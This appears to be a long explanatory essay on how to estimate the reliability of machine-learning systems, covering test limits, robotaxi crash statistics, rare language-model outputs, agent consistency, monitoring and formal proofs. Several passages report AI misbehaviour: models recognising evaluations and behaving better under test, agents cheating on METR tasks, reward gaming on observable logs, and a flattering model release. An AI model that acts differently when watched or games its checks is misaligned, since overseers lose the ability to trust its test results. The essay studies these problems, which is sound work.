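The same thing happened in more practical systems. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test set. Although there were only 287 images from the new camera, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference. In another experiment, copies of the language model BERT rated the similarity of sentences about equally well, but some relied on stereotypes much more than others. The correlation between how strongly a copy treated a profession as female and the actual share of women in it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

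All of these models are old, so the experiments do not show how much copies of a current system would differ. However, a larger image classifier trained on far more data had the same problem, which suggests that scale alone does not remove it.

Developers can also use disagreement between copies as a warning. Pairs of copies disagreed about 51% of photographs showing everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Developers can measure disagreement without knowing the correct answers, but it understates the error rate. The copies were wrong about roughly 74% of the unusual photographs, so they often made the same mistake. In the pneumonia example, all accurate copies would agree about asthma, so comparing them would give no warning.

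### Estimating accuracy without the answers

Developers often have plenty of inputs from the new conditions but no correct labels for them. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan et al., 2022) shows that estimating a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled inputs requires an assumption about how conditions have changed.

Suppose a new clinic sends 1,000 unlabelled eye scans, and the classifier marks 300 as diseased. The scans and outputs would be the same whether the classifier was right about all of the scans or wrong about all of them, so no calculation on these data alone can determine its accuracy.

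A classifier's overall accuracy in a new setting can be estimated on the assumption that its accuracy for each group of patients stays the same. If it is right about 95% of younger patients and 80% of older ones, its accuracy at a clinic where 70% of patients are older would be 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 80%, or 84.5%. For this estimate, the clinic needs only its patients' ages. The assumption would fail in the pneumonia example, because patients with asthma would die at a different rate once the hospital stopped giving them intensive care.

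Garg and colleagues also propose a method that uses the classifier's confidence to estimate its accuracy in new conditions. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar examples above it equals the classifier's known accuracy on those examples. The share of new examples above the same threshold is then the estimated accuracy. These estimates were close to the true accuracy on many benchmarks, but the method fails if the classifier becomes more or less overconfident in the new conditions, which developers cannot check without labels.

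### What a language model's text reveals

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It selects each token based on a window of recent text, then adds the token to that window. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) treats this window as the model's state and examines whether a user can recover it from the output.

The state of a language model is easier to observe than that of a car in traffic. If the context window holds 1,000 tokens, then after the model has produced 1,000 tokens, the window contains only the model's output, so anyone who has read that output knows the whole state. A user who also knows the original prompt knows the state from the start.

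But to predict what the model will write next, the user would need the model's parameters as well as the state. Even developers who have the parameters generally find out by running the model on that text.

Companies also usually put their own instructions, a system prompt, before the user's text. If the user cannot read these instructions, different states can produce the same output. Liu and colleagues tried 100 single-token system prompts and read up to 100 tokens of output. In the worst case, 35% of GPT-2's possible internal paths produced identical text, compared with 20% for LLaMA-2-7B.

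A user can reduce this ambiguity by choosing the input carefully. When Liu and colleagues searched for an input that would make GPT-2's answers differ as much as possible, the largest group of indistinguishable paths shrank to about 1% of the total. The search allowed inputs that do not correspond to real words, so an ordinary user might not do as well.

These models are now very old and their system prompts were unrealistically short, so the percentages have little bearing on current products. But the ambiguity does not depend on the model's age. For example, a bank could instruct its assistant to recommend the bank's own mortgages, and a customer who asks only about credit cards might get the same answers as without the instruction.

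### Tests that a model can recognise

Evaluators, like the bank's customer, can ask only a limited number of questions. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if two policies behave identically in every conversation a test can produce, but differently in some others, no analysis of the test results can determine which policy the model has.

The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and of the model's replies. Both policies give the same probabilities to all replies in the test, so they give the same probability to every possible set of results. Repeating the test doesn't help distinguish the policies, because the results have the same distribution under both.

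The theorem assumes that two such policies exist, and in theory they nearly always do. Its practical importance depends on whether training produces them. Experiments by D'Amour and colleagues show that ordinary training can produce models that match on one test and differ on another, without anyone intending it. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result and accepts that tests can detect failures and provide useful evidence about the conditions they cover.

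The paper is mainly concerned with models that recognise tests. In a simplified example, a program has to cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test maps have visible guardrails, but only half of the maps in deployment do. One program always avoids the lava. Another depends on the guardrails and falls in without them. A third takes a dangerous shortcut whenever there are few guardrails. All three pass every test, so the results don't distinguish the second program, which is fragile, from the third, which pursues a different goal when the cue is missing.

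Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between testing and use. If a model's inputs carry I nats of information about whether it is being tested (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the probability of any action can differ between the two settings by at most √(2I). With I = 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. To guarantee a difference of no more than 1 point, evaluators would have to reduce I to 0.00005. They could approach this by building tests from real requests, although a sample will probably omit the rarest ones.

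Current tests are much easier to recognise than that. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell the two apart. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline and 0.5 for chance.

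A score of 0.83 implies that some threshold separates the two groups by at least 42 percentage points. A model that misbehaved only when it judged a conversation to be real could therefore misbehave at a rate at least 42 percentage points higher in real conversations than in tests. This difference is calculated, and the experiment is not evidence that any model behaves this way.

The models in this experiment also answered a direct question about whether they were looking at a test. Another measure is how often a model mentions this possibility without being asked. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model did so in about 13% of transcripts from automated safety tests. This figure may underestimate how often the model recognises a test, since a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Both measurements are about a year old, and the rates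 for newer models may be quite different.

### Recovering a world model from behaviour

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a more optimistic result. It proves that anyone who can give a sufficiently capable agent enough different goals can work out from its choices how its environment behaves. The agent must therefore have learned this information, even if its designers never gave it an explicit world model.

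One way to estimate a probability from an agent's behaviour is to give it goals that offer a choice. Suppose a researcher wants to know the probability p that a door opens when a robot pushes it. The robot can achieve its goal either by turning left first and then having the door open on at most k of the next 100 pushes, or by turning right first and then having it open on more than k. A competent robot will choose the option more likely to succeed. If it turns right for every k up to 29 and left from 30 onwards, p is about 0.3.

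The error in the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the number of sub-goals that the agent can pursue in sequence, and δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible success rate. For n = 100, δ = 0.1 and p = 0.3, the estimate is accurate to within about 0.07. Better agents, and agents that can handle longer goals, must contain more accurate models. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not contain any such model.

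Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error of the recovered model was still low and fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

The method is least informative about rare events, which often matter most for reliability. With the same n and δ, the error for an event with a probability of 0.001 can be as large as 0.0047, almost five times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence without learning that the event is possible.

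The theorem also does not remove the ambiguity about the medical AI. It lets a researcher recover how often each result follows each action in the environment where the agent is competent. Bellot and colleagues already assume that observers know these frequencies, and both of the AI's possible internal models give the same frequencies. Richens and colleagues themselves note that an agent can achieve new goals in a familiar environment without knowing which of two simultaneous changes caused the other, but may need to know this when the environment changes.

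Their proof assumes that the agent observes the complete state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and also allows the agent to act at random. The extended theorem covers even an environment in which every state gives the same observation, so that an agent could never learn from its observations what its actions do.

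The explanation is that the theorem defines goals in terms of the true state, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. In the proof, the agent deliberately chooses only its first action, which commits it to one of the two results, and then moves at random until the result is settled. It incurs no penalty for taking a long time. Cifuentes notes that a time penalty might make the theorem false, and that an agent whose goals refer only to observations need not know the underlying world at all.

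Developers often train agents on goals that depend on what evaluators can observe. If an assistant's reward depends on whether a log appears to show a successful installation, it can perform perfectly without learning how often installations really succeed. The extension to partial observability therefore does not guarantee that a world model recovered from such an assistant would include facts its evaluators could not see.

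### Evidence from inside the system

Developers with access to a model's internal activations do not have to rely on its behaviour alone. As Richens and colleagues point out, an agent's choices are a function of its activations, so the activations contain at least as much information as the choices. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello and worked out the position of the pieces from its activations. When they altered the activations to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

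A model's activations are useful evidence about untested conditions, because two models that pass the same tests may have different activations. When Anthropic researchers suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent recognising a test, the model misbehaved more in some of the tests. It had apparently behaved well in those tests partly because it recognised them, which the unmodified model's results could not have shown.

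Inspecting a model's internals can also give ambiguous results. Researchers usually find a representation by training a smaller model, called a probe, to predict some fact from the original model's activations. Richens and colleagues warn that it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the original model or in the probe, and that a probe may need retraining when conditions change. Santos-Grueiro adds that nobody has established how to tell an internal feature that reflects dependable good behaviour from one that is active only under test conditions.

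Researchers also have to know what they are probing for. With Othello, they know that the board has 64 squares and what can occupy each one. To predict the medical AI's choice for patients on the second drug, inspectors would need to find out what its model contains about patients whose blood pressure the drug changes. They would look for this only if they already suspected that blood pressure mattered.

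## Estimating reliability from tests and operation

Developers can estimate a system's reliability by running it many times and counting the failures, even if they cannot predict its behavior from its internals. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs and how closely they resemble later use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when

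p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

When a system completes n trials without a failure, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its failure rate. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a run of n trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If a robotaxi completes 1,000 trips without a crash, the 95% upper confidence bound on its crash probability is about 0.3% per trip, or one crash in about 330 trips. A human driver who crashed that often would be very unsafe, so 1,000 crash-free trips are weak evidence of safety, even though the car may be far safer than the bound. The bound is about 3/n after n trips without a crash, 4.7/n if there was one crash, and 6.3/n if there were two. The same figures apply to continuous operation, with n counted in hours or miles.

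### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation has a much stricter standard. For a failure that could bring down an airliner, the usual target is at most one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 3 billion hours without a failure. Running continuously, one computer would need about 340,000 years to reach that total, and 10,000 computers would need about 34 years.

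*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers ways around this problem. One is to fix each bug that testing reveals and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. This also needs an impractical amount of testing, because failures soon become too rare to show whether the trend is continuing.

Another option is to have separate teams write two programs for the same job, so that one can take over if the other fails. If each program fails once in about 32,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Testing each program to the 32,000-hour level takes about 95,000 hours, or 40 days on 100 computers.

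The weak point is the assumption that the two programs fail independently. If just one in 1,000 of the first program's failures coincides with a failure of the second, the pair fails about 30 times as often as the target allows, and testing would again take billions of hours to rule out such an overlap. A 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already produced evidence against independence. In it, 27 programmers separately wrote a program to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than expected by chance.

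Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. Imagine an observer who at first considers every failure rate equally plausible and then watches a system run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only one half. For the risk of failure in the next hour to fall to one in a billion, the software has to run for about a billion hours without failing. An observer can reach that confidence after a short test only if they were almost as confident before it. Some aircraft software may well meet this target, and Littlewood and Strigini did not claim otherwise, but its makers could not have demonstrated this by testing before it carried passengers.

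### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, from design reviews, simulations or the record of similar systems. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could justify that much detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only one or two beliefs, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic set of probabilities consistent with them.

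Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most some larger value p. The most pessimistic assumption places the probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. A system just above p is unacceptable, but it is less likely than any worse system to reveal itself by failing during the test. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most p is at least

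θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

If the assessor is 90% confident that the failure rate is no more than a tenth of the limit p, about 0.83/p failure-free trials raise confidence that the rate is within p to 95%, compared with 3/p under the rule of three. If the assessor starts only 50% confident, 3.3/p trials are needed, so weak prior evidence does not reduce the testing required. Even with 90% initial confidence, a target of one failure in a billion hours requires 830 million failure-free hours.

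Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied this method to self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. The method is more promising for cars than for airliners because the human driving record to beat is far worse than one failure in a billion hours, and a large fleet accumulates miles quickly.

### From 275 million miles to a comparison with people

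Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, estimated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their fatality rate matches that of human drivers. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

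The distance of 275 million miles is no longer an obstacle. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the growth at about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, the fleet would drive 275 million miles in five and a half quarters, or about 72 weeks. Waymo has given a slightly higher rate of over 4 million miles a week. At 6 million miles a week, the fleet would need 46 weeks.

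The condition of no deaths is harder to meet. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into several vehicles, including an empty, stationary Waymo, and one person died. If that crash counts as a failure, the required distance rises from 275 million to 435 million miles. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but excluding such crashes from Waymo's record while counting them in the record of human drivers would bias the comparison.

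Comparing crash rates can also be unfair if one rate counts crashes and the other counts crashed vehicles. Waymo points out that the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. A crash between two cars counts once in a national count of crashes, but once for each car in a count of crashed vehicles. A fleet as safe as everyone else's would therefore seem 1.8 times as dangerous if researchers compared its rate of crashed vehicles with the national rate of crashes.

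An upper bound is also much easier to obtain than a measurement. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, which is 44 years at 50 million miles a quarter. Researchers therefore compare more frequent outcomes. Waymo gives these rates per million miles for five metropolitan areas:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
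|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row implies about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. With so few crashes, the estimated reduction is quite uncertain, but its standard 95% interval still runs from roughly 85% to 99%.

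The most recent peer-reviewed paper that Waymo lists is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano et al., 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The figures in the table come from applying the same methods to almost five times the distance, but journal reviewers have checked only the methods and the earlier results.

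### How fair is the benchmark?

The human rates come from police records for the counties where Waymo operates. They cover only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, excluding freeways, and are weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. The human injury rate in the benchmark is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a comparison with a national average could badly overstate or understate Waymo's relative safety.

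Police never hear about many minor crashes, while Waymo has to report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury. The researchers therefore raise the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The airbag and serious-injury comparisons don't use this adjustment.

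Waymo's injury rate is probably also lower because many of its cars are empty. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) finds in state data that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive. A human-driven car always has a driver who can be hurt, so a crash of the same force is less likely to injure anyone if one of the cars is empty. This is unlikely to explain most of the difference in injury rates, because airbag deployments depend mainly on the force of the crash and show the same 82% reduction.

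The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo argues that this is the right comparison for measuring the effect on existing traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis can accept that argument, but a sober person deciding whether to take one home would want a comparison with sober, attentive drivers. Waymo's researchers also lack the data to adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

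None of these criticisms seems large enough to reverse the result for ordinary streets in those five areas. They do not address other roads, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see the restriction to pre-mapped urban roads as a limitation of the data.

An average can also hide large differences between types of crash. Waymo's injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, but rear-end crashes, which made up nearly half of all its injury crashes, were only 48% below it. A table of crashes by type omits situations that seldom lead to a collision.

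### When the trials are not identical

All these calculations assume that past and future miles are trials of the same system under the same conditions, but software updates change the system. If Waymo replaced its software every four weeks, each version would drive about 15 million miles. If a version had no serious injuries in that distance, the upper bound on its serious injury rate would be 0.2 per million miles, about equal to the human benchmark. If it had no deaths, the upper bound on its fatality rate would be 20 per 100 million miles, or 18 times the national rate. Nobody can establish the fatality rate of one version before the next replaces it, so developers have to assume that each version is nearly as good as the last, or better.

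Engineers cannot reuse their old estimate for a new version of a program, even if they are certain that the new version is better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) proved this in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One*. Suppose engineers consider it equally likely that the old program is perfect or that it fails once in 1,000 uses. The new version is perfect if the old one was, and otherwise fails once in 2,000 uses. After 3,000 trials of the new version without a failure, the correct estimate of its failure rate is about 9 in 100,000. Using the old program's probabilities would give about 5 in 100,000. The improvement made any remaining fault harder to detect, so passing the test is weaker evidence that there is none.

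Expanding into new territory also changes the trials used to estimate reliability. Waymo now carries passengers in 14 cities, including Denver, but its safety data cover only five areas, none with appreciable snowfall. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion of that size within a single week. Waymo also has evidence from the test drives and safety reviews it conducts before opening a city, but the 271.3 million miles in its safety data include almost no driving on snow.

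Waymo's years of good driving on city streets did not test how its cars would respond to construction zones at freeway speed. The company added freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco in 2025. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that its cars drove into such zones six times around Phoenix and seven times around San Francisco in April and May 2026. The recall notice attributes the incidents to software that failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo suspended freeway driving and resumed it in the summer. In November, according to Engadget, the California authorities banned its cars from the state's freeways after three more entered closed construction zones, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Nobody was hurt in these later incidents.

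Conditions that affect a whole fleet at once, such as San Francisco's blackout, reduce the number of independent trials. If the main danger comes from city-wide emergencies, and a fleet has been through ten without a disaster, then n is ten, however many miles the cars drove. The exact upper bound on the probability of disaster is then 26% per emergency.

### Violations after the repair

In December 2025, Waymo recalled driverless vehicles over a fault that a software update had introduced and that crash statistics could not reveal. A rule against holding up priority vehicles could make a stopped car start moving while a school bus's lights were still flashing. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* dates the fault to software releases from 20 August 2025 until just before 5 November.

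Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by the time of the August release, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents of the cars passing stopped school buses, including one in which a student was still in the road. Nobody was injured, so the injury rates do not include these violations, and their total number remains uncertain. The regulator NHTSA reasoned from the fleet's 2 million miles a week that other similar incidents had probably occurred.

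Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November, but the violations continued. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* mentions a 20th citation in Austin after the announced repair, while BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports at least five violations after it. The two accounts may count from different dates. The NTSB is investigating further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. NHTSA has been reviewing the repair since November 2026 because most of the violations came after it. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that 2,895 cars are under review.

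The January incidents are enough to show that the repair was incomplete. The fact that most violations came after the repair is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it does not account for distance driven. If there were, for example, 20 violations in 25 million miles before the repair and 25 in 50 million miles after it, most would have come after the repair, but the rate per mile would have fallen by almost 40%.

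Waymo's defence has a similar gap. The company told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026, an encouraging change from the 12 it received in less than two months the previous autumn. But schools were closed for part of the time since March, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. The cars may also have met fewer buses. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, had asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at certain times, as the school district requested. Avoiding the buses would protect children just as well, but the lack of citations would then not be evidence about the software.

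Reliability here is best measured per encounter with a stopped school bus. To show with 95% confidence that cars set off too early in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, engineers need 3,000 encounters without a violation. Waymo could stage many of these with hired buses and search its own logs for the rest. The staged encounters would have to include the conditions that lead the software to classify the car as blocking traffic, such as vehicles queuing behind it.

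### Rare outputs of language models

A language model can receive more requests in a day than a robotaxi fleet makes trips in a year. If 1,000 test prompts produce no dangerous answer, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of dangerous answers, or up to 3 million in a billion requests. Developers can get a better estimate by measuring how close each prompt came to producing a dangerous answer.

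Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed such a method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability p that the model produces the unwanted behaviour, even if it never does so in the test. When the behaviour is a particular text, they can calculate p by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives each successive word. They look at how the largest p grows with the number of prompts. Using extreme-value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, they plot −ln(−ln p) for the highest-scoring prompts against the logarithm of the number of prompts. The points fall roughly on a straight line, which developers can extend to larger numbers of prompts.

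Suppose the largest probability is typically one in a billion among 100 prompts and one in a million among 1,000. The exponent falls from 9 to 6, and if the plot is a straight line, it falls to two thirds of its previous value with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is then one in 10,000 among 10,000 prompts, one in about 460 among 100,000, and one in about 60 among a million. A model that seemed extremely safe in testing would therefore produce the behaviour fairly readily for some user.

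The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the exponent for 1,000 prompts had been 6.5 instead of 6, the forecast for a million would be one in 280. Jones and colleagues tested their method by forecasting for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had used. They report that 86% of their forecasts of the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is enough to warn developers that a behaviour will appear after release, but not to certify that it will stay below a given limit.

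The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did. People who deliberately search for a harmful answer do not choose prompts at random, and a popular new use can suddenly change the mix of prompts. Extending the straight line also assumes that untried prompts will follow the same trend. A behaviour that depends on one particular phrase could have a negligible probability on every test prompt but a high probability on prompts that contain the phrase.

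### Repeating an agent's task

Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can fail on a task they completed an hour earlier. Yao and colleagues (2024) introduced a measure of this, pass^k, in *τ-bench*, a test of simulated customer service. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally difficult, it would have completed only about 2% on all eight, so the failures depended partly on the task and partly on chance.

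The 2026 reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' accuracy had improved much faster than their reliability. Between runs, agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order. They coped fairly well with simulated technical faults, but rewording the instructions could still change the result. An unusually worded request may therefore be a greater risk than a server that fails to respond.

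Repeated runs are expensive, so researchers often do only a few per task, which gives little evidence about any one task. An agent that succeeds five times out of five could still have a failure rate of up to 45% at the 95% confidence level. Using so few runs also inflates the study's consistency score, (2p − 1)². For a task that an agent completes exactly half the time, the average score from five runs is 0.2 instead of 0 unless researchers correct for the inflation. Averages over hundreds of tasks are much more dependable than single-task results.

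All of this assumes that evaluators can recognise a success. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours when attempts that involved cheating counted as failures to more than 270 hours when the same attempts counted as successes. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement.

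The range is so wide because METR fits a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths and finds where it crosses 50%. If cheating counts as success, the agent completes most of even the longest tasks, and the crossing point lies beyond any task in the set, where the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. The lower figure is more relevant to reliability, because someone who uses an agent to fix a program would not accept a rigged test as a repair.

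A 50% success rate is also far below what most users need. For recent models, the horizon at 80% success has typically been about a fifth of the horizon at 50%. If the same curve holds at higher success rates, an agent with a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours would have a 99% horizon of about three minutes. This extrapolation is uncertain, but it explains how an agent can often complete a day's work and still need supervision on small jobs.

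### What monitoring can observe

After release, developers can keep counting failures if they can observe them. In *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, Murphy and Underwood cite a 2024 survey in which half the practitioners did not monitor their models' performance in use. They write that this would be professional negligence in conventional software. A conventional program often crashes or returns an error when something goes wrong, but a model that wrongly rejects a loan application returns an answer in the normal format at the normal speed.

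Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 37 practitioners in seven focus groups at banks, online shops and technology companies. Six groups tracked statistics of their models' predictions, but only four tracked real outcomes. One difficulty is that outcomes can take a long time to arrive. If a bank needs a year to find out whether borrowers repay, and retrains its model every month, its latest complete results describe a model that is twelve versions old.

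Some outcomes can't be observed because the system's own decision prevents them. A bank cannot learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Two groups dealt with this by not applying the system's decision to a small random share of cases. Suppose a bank rejects 10,000 applicants a month but lends to a random 1% of them anyway. If 20 of those 100 default, the bank can estimate that about 20% of all rejected applicants would have defaulted, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. The bank bears the losses on those 20 loans. Other groups could not run such experiments because of regulations or the risk of losses, much as a hospital could not withhold intensive care from a random share of its asthma patients to improve a model.

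When outcomes are unavailable, teams monitor proxies, such as the share of cases a model labels positive. One group knew that about 5% of its cases should be positive, so a jump to 20% would show that either the population or the model had changed. This proxy is good at detecting faulty data, which was the most common problem the groups described. It is much less useful when the inputs look normal but their meaning has changed. If fraudsters learn to imitate ordinary customers, a fraud detector will keep flagging its usual share of payments while missing a growing share of the fraud.

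Proxies also raise many false alarms. One team reduced them by reacting only when several signals changed together, such as missing values in an input and a shift in the predictions. This works for faults that affect several signals but misses those that affect only one. Another team took some months to discover that a filter had been removing a quarter of its data. Several teams relied on other people to notice problems, and one practitioner told the researchers, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool."

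Teams can limit the damage from a bad update by first releasing it to a small share of users, a practice called canarying. By the rule of three, a trial of 300,000 requests with no observed failures can rule out a failure rate above one in 100,000 with 95% confidence, provided that someone would have recognised a failure. Murphy and Underwood add that users' behaviour changes during a long trial and that several models in use at once can influence each other, so there is no stable baseline for comparison.

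User feedback arrives quickly, but it measures what users like at the time. Murphy and Underwood cite an OpenAI release that received favourable short-term feedback but turned out to be insincerely supportive. Approval could have risen because the model was better or because it was more flattering.

The people who notice a failure may not work for the developer. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in response to a media report, after an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo driving around a stopped bus. It is not publicly known whether Waymo's monitoring had already found the problem. A collision alarm could not have found it, because there were no collisions, and setting off early would have reduced the number of alarms for cars that stood still too long.

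## What a proof about a model says about the world

A mathematical proof can cover every situation in a model, including those too rare to turn up in testing, whereas a fleet's driving record covers only the situations its cars have encountered. But the proof applies to the model, so someone still has to check whether the model matches the real system and its surroundings.

### Assumptions, specification and requirement

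The computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson expressed this division of work in a short formula in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997):

K, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, a statement about the world such as "the car does not enter a closed lane". S is the specification, which states how the system must respond to its inputs. K is a set of assumptions about the environment. The symbol ⊢ means that K and S together logically imply R. A proof can establish this implication, but only observation can support the assumptions in K.

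Jackson used the reverse thrust of an airliner as an example. Pilots need reverse thrust to slow down after landing, but using it in the air could be fatal. In simplified form:

- Requirement: reverse thrust is available exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- Assumptions: the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway, and a sensor sends pulses exactly when the wheels turn.
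- Specification: the software makes reverse thrust available exactly when it receives pulses.

The requirement follows from the other statements. But on a very wet runway, tyres can slide on a film of water without turning. The first assumption is then false, and the pilot has no reverse thrust even though the proof contains no mistake.

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in rain and wind, and its braking systems were not all working until about nine seconds after touchdown. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. The aircraft's real control logic was more complicated than Jackson's version and also depended on the weight on the landing gear, but the software followed its specification.

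Zave and Jackson's formula is harder to apply to a system that learns to interpret images. An engineer can write down what a wheel sensor should do, but nobody has formally defined which images show a pedestrian or a closed lane. Researchers who want to prove something about such a system therefore need a substitute for the camera and the network that processes its images.

### Replacing the camera with a table of errors

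Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) built such a substitute in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, a study of an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A neural network estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing, and a controller steers accordingly. The analysis has four steps:

1. Sort the possible positions and headings into a few ranges.
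2. Run the network on images for which the true position is known, and count how often it reports each range when the aircraft is in each true range.
3. Treat these frequencies as probabilities, and combine them with the controller and the aircraft's motion in one model.
4. Use a program called a probabilistic model checker to calculate the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

A smaller, invented version with only two positions, "centre" and "edge", shows what the result depends on. At the centre, a correct estimate keeps the aircraft there and a wrong one lets it drift to the edge. At the edge, a correct estimate brings it back and a wrong one sends it off the taxiway. Engineers test 1,000 images from each position and find 20 errors at the centre and 10 at the edge. With error rates of 2% and 1%, the aircraft has a 1.9% chance of leaving the taxiway within 100 steps.

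The true error rates could be higher. The standard 95% intervals run from 1.2% to 3.1% at the centre and from 0.5% to 1.8% at the edge. If both rates are at the upper ends of their intervals, the chance of leaving the taxiway is about 5%. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed intervals for the same reason.

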